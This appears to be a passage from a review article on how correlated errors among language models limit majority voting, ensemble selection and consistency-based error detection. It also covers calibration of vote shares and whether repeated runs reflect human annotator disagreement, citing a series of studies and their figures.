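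| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The vote beat the best model only on MNLI, by two items in 1,000, and lost on the other three sets. Removing a model often raised the panel's accuracy. On MNLI, six of the nine possible removals did so, and dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro helped most, adding 1.3 points.

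All nine models were wrong on 51 MNLI items, where we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Some of the errors on the 51 items are matters of opinion, since fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the "correct" label on 22 of them. But the effective number was only 2.67 even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

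The prediction for independent voters comes from a simulation. Kohli sorted the items into three levels of human disagreement, estimated each model's typical errors at each level, and simulated nine voters making those errors independently. Differences in difficulty between the levels explained only 6.8% of the gap between 94% and 72%. But the simulation controls for difficulty only as far as human disagreement reflects it. If several models misjudge a sentence pair that people find easy, their shared errors still count as dependence, so difficulty for models could explain much more of the gap.

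Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature to 0.5 barely changed the effective number, which stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

### Were the human annotators more independent?

Kohli reports higher effective numbers for people (5.79 on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI). For each item, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the pooled human answers and treated the annotators as interchangeable, so these figures do not describe a fixed group of ten people.

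The comparison is therefore between ten people and nine models. The difference in group size matters little, because by the same formula nine people would have effective numbers of about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9.

A more serious problem is that the method counts the answer most annotators chose as correct. This means most annotators can't be wrong about the same item, whereas all the models can, and items like that raise the correlation between the models' errors. The comparison therefore favours humans.

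The human panel's ten labels for each item are also drawn from one pool, so its members, like seed-based workers, have no habits that carry over between items. The result shows that individual people's labels vary more around the human majority than the models' labels do, but not that people would share fewer mistakes when judged against an outside standard.

### Three other measurements

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers far more models, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random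 choice.

Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People working separately would also exceed it, and the study has no human comparison. The 60% also isn't an error correlation, which measures whether models tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose two models each get 20% of the questions wrong, independently, and so are both wrong on 4%. Their error correlation is zero even if they choose the same wrong option whenever both are wrong, as they must on yes-or-no questions.

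*Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reanalysed the answers of seven models to 555 four-option questions. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.285, which makes the seven equivalent to 2.58 independent models. Their most common answer was right on 88.6% of the questions, counting ties as errors, while the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right on 95.3%.

Correlation is probably not the main reason this vote lost. The other models' accuracies ranged from about 63% to 93%, yet each model's vote counted as much as Gemini's. For 99.8% of the questions, at least one of the seven models answered correctly. When Nee and colleagues weighted each model by its record on other questions in the same subject, the vote reached 96.2%, slightly above Gemini alone. A standard weighting of this kind gives a model that is right 95.3% of the time more than five times the weight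 of one that is right 63% of the time.

The highest correlation comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

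Spiro puts the effective number for the three models at about 1.3, but with a correlation of 0.77, the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or 1.18. At that correlation, the effective number approaches 1.3 only as the number of models grows without limit.

This measure also produces high correlations for forecasters who have nothing in common. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters independently pick random numbers around 50%, typically 10 points away from it. Both are far too low whenever an event happens and far too high whenever it doesn't. The outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each forecaster's errors and their random picks contribute only 0.01, so the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.25 / 0.26, or 0.96.

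Spiro compares the models' 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human crowds, taken from a 2014 paper. A fair comparison would apply the same measure to individual people on the same 568 questions. There is better evidence that the models are biased in the same direction, since all three overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

### Why do models make the same mistakes?

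The usual explanations for the similarity between models are that they learn from much the same text, that some come from the same developer, and that models become more alike as they become more accurate. Researchers have compared existing models rather than training new ones on different data to see what changes, so their results show associations but can't establish causes.

Whether two models share a developer seems to affect how independent they are, but often not by much. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from nine developers. The table shows these results alongside Kohli's.

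| Study and task | Same developer | Different developers |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 0.436 | 0.389 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.528 | 0.459 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.402 | 0.380 |

Kohli's first figure rests on only two pairs, and the three most correlated pairs in that study each combined models from different developers. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude and Gemini. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven developers gave an effective number of 1.93, compared with 2.09 for an average group of seven from the same panel. Choosing models from different developers therefore did not make the panel more independent.

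Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each factor was associated with how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong, holding the other factors fixed. On Helm, this rate was 2.2 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HuggingFace, having the same developer, having the same architecture, and both being that much more accurate were each associated with an increase of 5 to 8 points.

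Models could converge without learning the same misconceptions. As they improve, more of the questions they still get wrong have a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share an error. In the Fermi estimates, Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the answers as suspect and found that removing them made little difference, so such mistakes were not the main source of shared error there.

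Shared training text is the most natural explanation for similarities between models from different developers, and the hardest to test. Spiro also suggests similar preference training and similar architecture, and acknowledges that the study can't separate the three. Spiro found that the models' bias varied by topic in much the same way as the bias of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed, with a correlation of 0.87, which would fit models absorbing human biases from what people wrote. But this correlation is based on five topics and could be chance, and for questions resolved after ChatGPT's launch the correlation was −0.28.

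### Comparing these figures with repeated runs

It is tempting to set Kohli's 2.18 votes from nine models beside the 1.07 to 1.81 votes that Zhang and Martinez found in ten repeated runs. Several differences make that unsafe:

- **Which items count.** Zhang and Martinez computed their correlations within one true label, while Kohli's 0.391 covers all items. Within single labels, Kohli's effective number ranged from 1.85 for contradictions to 2.40 for neutral pairs. The correlation was higher than 0.391 for two of the three labels, perhaps because models differ in which label they overuse, and such differences lower the correlation only when the labels are pooled.
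- **What counts as an error.** Kohli, Nee and colleagues, and Chen record whether an answer is right or wrong. Kim and colleagues look at which wrong answer the models chose, and Spiro at how far a probability was from the outcome.
- **The scale of the correlation.** Some studies use a *latent* or tetrachoric correlation, which imagines a continuous score behind each right or wrong answer and estimates how closely those scores are related. On the same answers to MATH-500 problems, Chen got 0.53 with the ordinary correlation and 0.78 with the tetrachoric one.
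- **The task.** Even the format of a question matters. Chen gave models graduate-level science questions with answer options, and no question defeated all of them. With the options removed, every model failed on 10 of 79 questions.

A fair comparison needs both kinds of panel in one study. Chen took repeated samples from one strong model and single answers from six models of broadly similar accuracy. The error correlation was 0.80 for the repeated samples and 0.42 for the different models. By the formula, three repeated samples are then worth 1.15 independent votes, and answers from three different models are worth 1.63. Three different models beat three samples of the strong model by 2.7 points on average, though the lead ranged from 1 to 5 points depending on how Chen split the data. On MATH-500, where the different models had a correlation of 0.59, the lead was 2 points and could have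 been due to chance.

The Fermi study found the same pattern: different models are far from independent but clearly more independent than repeated runs.

### Choosing models whose errors differ

If models' answers overlap to different degrees, a user can try to choose a group with less overlap. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) start with the most accurate model. At each step they add the model whose answers give the most information about the correct label, given the answers of the models already chosen. An accurate model that nearly always repeats the first one's answers adds little information, and so does a model that answers differently but is mostly wrong.

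They tested this on medical exam questions turned into yes-or-no form, with 12 models to choose from. Four of the five most accurate models were from OpenAI, and the five together had an error rate of 17.0%. The method instead chose two OpenAI models, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a typical run, and reached 16.3%. On MMLU, six models chosen this way had an error rate of 14.1%, against 14.9% for the six most accurate.

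These gains are small. On the medical questions, the five most accurate models together did no better than the best of them, GPT-5-chat, which alone had an error rate of about 16.9%. The method also needs a lot of labelled data. Turkmen and colleagues used about 6,700 labelled questions to pick the models and to learn which label each pattern of answers indicates. Twelve models can produce 4,096 patterns, many of them too rare to learn from, and using all 12 made the results worse.

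Turkmen and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which scores each model by how much its answers reveal about the correct label, minus how much they overlap with the answers of the models already chosen. This rule did worse on the medical questions. The second model it chose was Llama-3.1-8B, which was right only 66% of the time, and the rule's error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

Turkmen and colleagues also derive a limit on what any team can achieve. If all models have the same accuracy α and the same latent correlation ρ, then even with unlimited models and the best possible way of combining them, the error rate cannot fall below:

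Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For models that are right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.55, the average among the 12 models on the medical questions, gives an error floor of 12.8%. At 0.90, the average for film reviews, the floor is 18.8%, barely below one model's 20% error rate. Choosing a team made little difference on the film reviews.

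### Votes that allow for dependence

Another remedy is to keep the same models and change how much their agreement counts. Suppose judge A is right 90% of the time, and judges B and C are each right 80% of the time. A says "yes", while B and C say "no". If the three are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, A's vote gives odds of 9 to 1 for "yes", and the votes of B and C together give odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1 for "no". "No" is then more likely to be correct, with a probability of 64%. But if C always copies B, their two votes count as one, the odds they give for "no" fall to 4 to 1, and "yes" becomes more likely, with a probability of 69%.

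*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) handles such cases with a model from physics that describes how neighbouring magnets influence one another. For each true label, the probability of a set of votes depends on one number per judge, for how readily that judge says yes, and one number per pair of judges, for how strongly they tend to say yes together. The method estimates these numbers from the votes, without correct labels. In its most flexible form, the pair numbers can differ between the two labels, so the pattern of agreement is also evidence about the answer.

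They tried it with six judges on three tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is accurate.

| Task | Plain majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Vote allowing for dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Kohli's results with other rules were much less encouraging. On MNLI, the plain vote scored 72.0%, Dawid-Skene 70.7%, and weighting models by accuracy 72.2%. A rule that set weights from the error correlations gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can get a third independent view from about 2.2 effective votes.

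That conclusion is too strong, because the effective number doesn't limit how much information a better rule can use from the pattern of votes. Balasubramanian and colleagues gained 7 or 8 points over the weighted vote with a panel that shared three models with Kohli's, although on different tasks. But they don't compare their method with the best single judge, which beat the plain vote on three of Kohli's four data sets.

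The method helps little when the workers are runs of one model with different seeds, because agreement between any two runs deserves the same weight. Accounting for the dependence between runs can still change how many yes votes are needed to decide, or how confident to be in the result.

### Do diversity measures predict the gain from voting?

A user might choose a team of models more quickly by computing a measure of diversity for each possible team and taking the team with the highest score. Donghwan Kim, who had counted three-model votes and found that they rarely beat their best member, used the same votes to audit five such measures.

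One of them, which Kim calls strict diversity, is the share of items on which at least one model of a pair is wrong. It turned out to be almost the same thing as low accuracy, with a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the group's average error rate. Much of this is arithmetic:

strict diversity = 2 × average error rate − share of items on which both are wrong

Two models that are each wrong on 10% of items, and both wrong on 5%, score 0.15. Two models that are each wrong on 40% of items, and both wrong on 25%, score 0.55. The second pair looks far more diverse mainly because it makes more mistakes.

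Kim then controlled for accuracy. The table shows how two of the measures correlate with the gain from voting, which is the vote's accuracy minus the best member's.

| Measure and adjustment | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict diversity, no adjustment | −0.68 | −0.57 | −0.43 |
| Strict diversity, best and average accuracy held constant | +0.32 | +0.24 | +0.01 |
| Both wrong, best and average accuracy held constant | −0.40 | −0.52 | −0.18 |
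| Both wrong, all three accuracies held constant | −0.28 | −0.20 | −0.07 |

Without the adjustment, diversity appears harmful because the diverse groups contain weak models. With it, groups whose members fail together less often gain somewhat more on the first two tests. This link weakens when all three accuracies are held constant, and on MuSiQue it could be zero throughout. When Kim used the five measures to predict gains on new items, none added much to predictions based on the three accuracies alone.

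Part of the remaining link is also arithmetic. For three models, the gain is exactly:

gain = 1 − B − 3D + 2F

B is the best member's accuracy, D is the share of items on which two members are both wrong, averaged over the three pairs, and F is the share on which all three are wrong. A higher D lowers the gain by definition unless F rises with it. Measures that look only at pairs can't detect F, and it can decide the result. Here are two groups of three models, with four equally common kinds of item:

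| Kind of item | Who is wrong in group 1 | Who is wrong in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | nobody |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both groups, every model is right half the time and every pair has an error correlation of zero, so the effective number of independent models is 3. But the majority vote is right on 75% of the items in group 1 and 25% in group 2.

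Chen shows that pairwise correlations aren't enough to determine how often every model fails at once, a rate that limits how accurate any vote can be. On MATH-500, all 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, missed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. That statistical model assumes the same kind of bell-curve dependence as the error floor above, so the floor may be too low for large teams.

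A newer measure did retain some predictive power with accuracy held constant. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a file compressor. Two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than separately. After correcting for length and character frequency, they used the remaining difference to measure how differently two models write.

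Pairs of models whose writing differed more gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten tests. The correlation averaged −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity in meaning. This measure is easy to use because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Teams of five chosen with it gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other teams of similar accuracy. They gave only slightly more correct answers, since a team gave no answer unless at least three members agreed. Tieman and Markou compare teams with other teams, so their result doesn't show whether the chosen teams would beat their own best member.

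## Does agreement among repeated runs show that an answer is right, or that people would agree?

When a model is run ten times, the split in the votes reflects only the model's own probabilities for that item. Agreement among nine of the runs doesn't by itself show that the answer is probably right, or that most human annotators would give it, because a model can assign a high probability to an answer that is false or that people dispute.

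### Using disagreement to flag errors

Manakul and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, SelfCheckGPT, in 2023. According to *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), it looks for errors by measuring whether several answers sampled from one model are consistent. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) give the usual reasoning in *Verify when Uncertain*. If a model has learned the answer, it should put most of its probability on it, so the runs agree; otherwise it spreads its probability over several plausible answers, and the runs differ. The check needs no correct labels and no access to the model's internals, so it also works on hosted services.

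For one-word labels, it's easy to see whether two runs agree. Free-text answers are harder, because two runs can word the same answer differently. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by measuring how much the answers vary in meaning. A typical check works like this:

1. Ask the question once at a low temperature, such as 0.1. This is the answer to check.
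2. Ask the same question ten more times at a temperature of 1.
3. Have another language model compare the ten answers in pairs, and put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other.
4. Work out the share p of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy:

H = −(the sum of p × log₂ p over all groups)

H is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and 3.32 if they all mean different things. A higher H means the answer from step 1 is more doubtful.

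Suppose three models have to say which planet has the most known moons. The right answer is Saturn, but some older texts say Jupiter.

| Model | Ten sampled answers, grouped by meaning | Entropy | Answer to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knows the answer | Saturn 10 | 0 | Saturn (right) |
| B is guessing | Jupiter 4, Saturn 3, Uranus 2, Neptune 1 | 1.85 | Jupiter (wrong) |
| C learned from old texts | Jupiter 10 | 0 | Jupiter (wrong) |

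The grouping matters for model A. If A worded "Saturn" in ten different ways, a program that compared only the wording would count ten different answers and give A the maximum entropy.

Semantic entropy catches B's error but misses C's, because it can't distinguish a mistake repeated ten times from a fact repeated ten times. Farquhar and colleagues therefore aim to detect only *confabulations*, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, which they describe as a subset of the false statements that models make up. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) mentions the same gap in methods that sample several answers. Extra votes also can't correct an error like C's.

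### Errors that every run repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well error detectors catch these repeated errors. They called an error *self-consistent* if the model's answer at temperature 0 was wrong and 15 more samples at temperature 0.5 all meant the same thing. They ran several detectors on four open models and two sets of factual questions, once with only self-consistent errors and once with only errors that varied.

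The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the range of AUROC scores across the four models and two question sets.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
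| Average token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.81 to 0.93 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail in the last column, because Tan and colleagues chose those errors for the agreement among their samples. It can even score below 0.5, because some right answers vary a little and so look more doubtful than the errors. The drop for the other detectors is more informative. Even a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to recognise errors from a model's internal activity, worked less well on repeated errors.

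Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs than the smaller ones, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If this continues in larger models, checking whether runs agree will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors. The counts depend on the temperature, though, because some errors that repeat every time at 0.5 would vary at 1.

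### How often is the answer right when most runs agree?

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used a much larger set of runs. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants ran three GPT-4.1 models 50 times per question on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, and on AIME, the maths contest. This produced 265,000 answers. These are the results on GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options:

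| Model | Vote right, all cases | Cases with at least 80% agreement | Vote right in those cases | Vote right in the other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% | 35% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Runs of GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, agreed most often, but their agreement was the weakest evidence that an answer was right. When at least 40 of its 50 runs agreed, the chance that the answer was right rose only from 48% to 52%. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, the same level of agreement raised the chance from 58% to 72%. For every model, low agreement was a useful sign that the answer might be wrong.

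Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions and checked whether the majority still chose the same content. The majority choice stayed the same on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models were unusually unlikely to choose option D, whatever it contained. It is therefore better to shuffle the options between runs, so that a preference for a position shows up as disagreement.

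None of these models had training in extended reasoning, and Ding found that a few of the questions looked ambiguous or had a wrong answer key. A smaller check with newer Claude models gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of the questions where it reached that level of agreement. The difference between the two models is only suggestive, because the check used so few questions and ten runs on each.

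Agreement is better for deciding when to stop sampling. A rule that stopped once the runs reached a consensus used 20 runs on average instead of 50, with the same error rate. But agreement was a poor guide to which questions needed a bigger model. When Ding simulated passing smaller models' low-agreement questions to GPT-4.1, accuracy reached at most 36%, compared with 40% when GPT-4.1 mini answered every question.

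### Comparing answers across models

A second model may not share the first one's mistake, so it can reveal errors that repeated runs hide. Xue and colleagues first estimated the best result that a check based on one model could achieve, by training a neural network to spot errors from the full table of agreement between ten runs. The best existing formulas did almost as well as the network, so a new formula for the same runs could improve on them only a little.

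The researchers then added ten answers from a second model. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, AUROC rose by up to 0.07 to 0.10 on average, depending on the question set. Even a weaker second model helped a strong one. But the two-model check used more runs in this comparison.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, used two methods to judge one model's answer, keeping the number of runs equal. One method compared ten of the model's own runs with each other, and the other compared its runs with those of a panel of five models that answered twice each. Both treated a larger average difference in meaning as a sign of error. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each data set supplied 100 items.

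Over all the data, AUROC rose from 0.707 with ten runs of one model to 0.746 with the panel. Here are the averages over the five models on six of the ten data sets:

| Data set | Ten runs of one model | Two runs of each of five models | Wrong answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 0.58 | 0.73 | 29 to 42 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.66 | 0.80 | 3 to 7 |
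| German-English translation | 0.74 | 0.87 | 3 to 9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.77 | 0.82 | 35 to 50 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 31 to 65 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 20 to 35 |

Two of the three largest gains were measured on fewer than ten errors per model, so HotpotQA provides the strongest evidence. But on GSM8K, using the panel lowered AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63 for answers from Llama, the most accurate model, probably because the weaker models often disagreed with it when it was right. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the method works best when a question has one correct answer that all models would phrase in much the same way. It works less well for summaries, since two good summaries can differ a lot.

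The two studies conflict on when to consult the second model. To save money, Xue and colleagues call it only when the first model's runs agree moderately, and accept the answer when they agree strongly. But Hamidieh and colleagues found that the panel separated right from wrong answers best when one model's runs agreed strongly. Skipping those cases saves computing time but misses errors like model C's. If the budget allows only some checks, it seems sensible to use some of them on a random sample of the unanimous answers.

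A second model helps less the more often it repeats the first one's errors, and estimates of how often this happens differ widely. Tan and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error across runs. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance.

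Much of this difference comes from how the two studies counted. Tan and colleagues' figure includes questions that Llama got right, while Ding's covers only questions that both models got wrong. Ding's questions also had only three wrong options, whereas an open question allows any number of wrong answers. GPT-4.1 was wrong on roughly half of the 46 questions, and each Claude model repeated its error on perhaps a quarter to two-fifths of the ones it got wrong. Agreement between models is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between runs, but it still isn't proof, since Kohli's nine judges were also sometimes unanimously wrong.

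### Does a vote share of 80% mean 80% correct?

A set of probabilities is *calibrated* if answers given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. We have no particular reason to expect vote shares to be calibrated, and they can be too high or too low.

Suppose eleven independent annotators each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. On average, 80% of the votes go to the right answer, but the majority is right on 98.8% of the questions, so the vote share understates how reliable the majority is. Now suppose the eleven votes come from runs of one model that is right on 80% of the questions and gives the same answer to a question on every run. Every vote is unanimous, but the majority is right only 80% of the time.

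In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (October 2026), Singer, Arab and colleagues tested vote shares on 39 data sets with human annotators and two with language models. They sorted items by vote share and measured the average gap between the share and the accuracy. For human crowds, the gap averaged 12.0 percentage points, and the shares were mostly too low, as with the independent annotators in the example. Dawid-Skene, which estimates each annotator's reliability, had a gap of 13.6 points and was mostly overconfident.

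Their language-model crowd had eleven distinct models, ten small open ones and GPT-5.4-nano. On 800 yes-or-no questions about whether one text implies another, its vote shares were nearly calibrated, with a gap of 1.5 or 2.0 points (the text and a table differ). For human annotators on the same questions, the gap was 16.9 points. The models' shared errors may have raised their vote shares about enough to offset the usual underconfidence, so the good result may be partly luck. On the other data set, apparently 265 medical questions, the gap was 9.2 points.

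These figures don't apply to repeated runs, whose vote shares are only as well calibrated as the model's own probabilities. Ding's results are the closest evidence. On GPQA Diamond, the gap between the vote share over 50 runs and the accuracy ranged from 22 to 41 points and was largest for GPT-4.1. Those questions were much harder than Singer and colleagues', which probably explains some of the difference.

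Singer and colleagues tried to correct the vote shares with a formula that stretches or shrinks them all, using one number fitted to labelled items. This cut the gap from 9.2 to 5.9 points on one language-model data set but raised it from 2.0 to 11.9 on the other. A simpler precaution is to label a few hundred items by hand and count how often the vote is right at each level of agreement. These counts apply only to the model, prompt and kind of item tested.

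### Why runs and people disagree for different reasons

Repeated runs differ only in their random draws from the model's probabilities, whereas people differ because they know different things, hold different values and read the instructions differently. Suppose 60% of people would call a comment offensive. A model that has learned to give the most common label may answer "offensive" in every run, which matches the majority but doesn't show that 40% of people would disagree.

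Some kinds of training may make this worse. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check predicted the majority's label better than they predicted the proportion of people who disagree, perhaps because such training rewards one right answer. In the survey test by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o's repeated answers matched real opinions less well than the distribution it stated in a single answer.

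Even if the runs matched the human split on every item, they would miss patterns across items. Suppose two comments offend the same half of the population. Then 50% of people object to both. Seed-based workers have no lasting views, so if each has a 50% chance of objecting to each comment, only 25% will object to both. A researcher using these workers to check whether the population has two camps would miss them.

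### Do unstable labels mark the texts that divide people?

Repeated runs could help find contested items even if they get the proportions wrong. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* tested this on 1,400 texts from 14 political science studies. Three doctoral students, who also wrote the study, labelled each text yes or no and disagreed on 395 of them.

The study's main result is about disagreement between 13 different models. Two models picked at random gave different labels about 8% of the time where the three people agreed, and about 25% of the time where the people were split. Crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models most.

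An appendix tests repeated runs of a single model. The researchers ran seven open models ten times on each text at a temperature of 1, and counted the texts on which the label changed at least once:

| Model | Changed, people agreed | Changed, people split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 11.9% | 15.0% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 2.1% | 3.3% |
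| Gemma 3-27B | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 1.9% |

The difference is statistically significant only for the first three models. When GPT-OSS-20B's label changes between runs, that is a fairly good sign that people disagree about the text. By a rough count, people disagreed on about 59% of the texts whose label changed, compared with 28% of all texts. A changing label from Qwen2.5-14B was probably at least as reliable a sign, but its labels rarely changed, and they stayed the same for 94% of the texts people disagreed on. A stable label from any of the last four models is almost no evidence that people would agree.

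Changing the prompt was better than changing the seed at picking out texts that people disagreed on. The researchers wrote 64 versions of each prompt by including or leaving out six parts, such as the definition of the topic. Six of the seven models, all but Mistral, changed their labels significantly more on the texts that divided people. The six included Qwen2.5-7B, whose repeated runs had shown no difference. In the studies where people agreed more, two randomly chosen versions of the prompt gave different labels with Qwen 5% of the time on texts that people agreed on and 16% of the time on texts that divided them. The comparison isn't exact, because some versions left out the classification rules, which changes the task.

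With three people per text, the only possible split is two to one, so none of these tests can show whether 70% agreement among a model's runs corresponds to 70% agreement among people. Some of the disagreement came from unclear instructions, not from differences of opinion. When the researchers rewrote the rules for one of the 14 tasks, agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed more closely with the people under the new rules.
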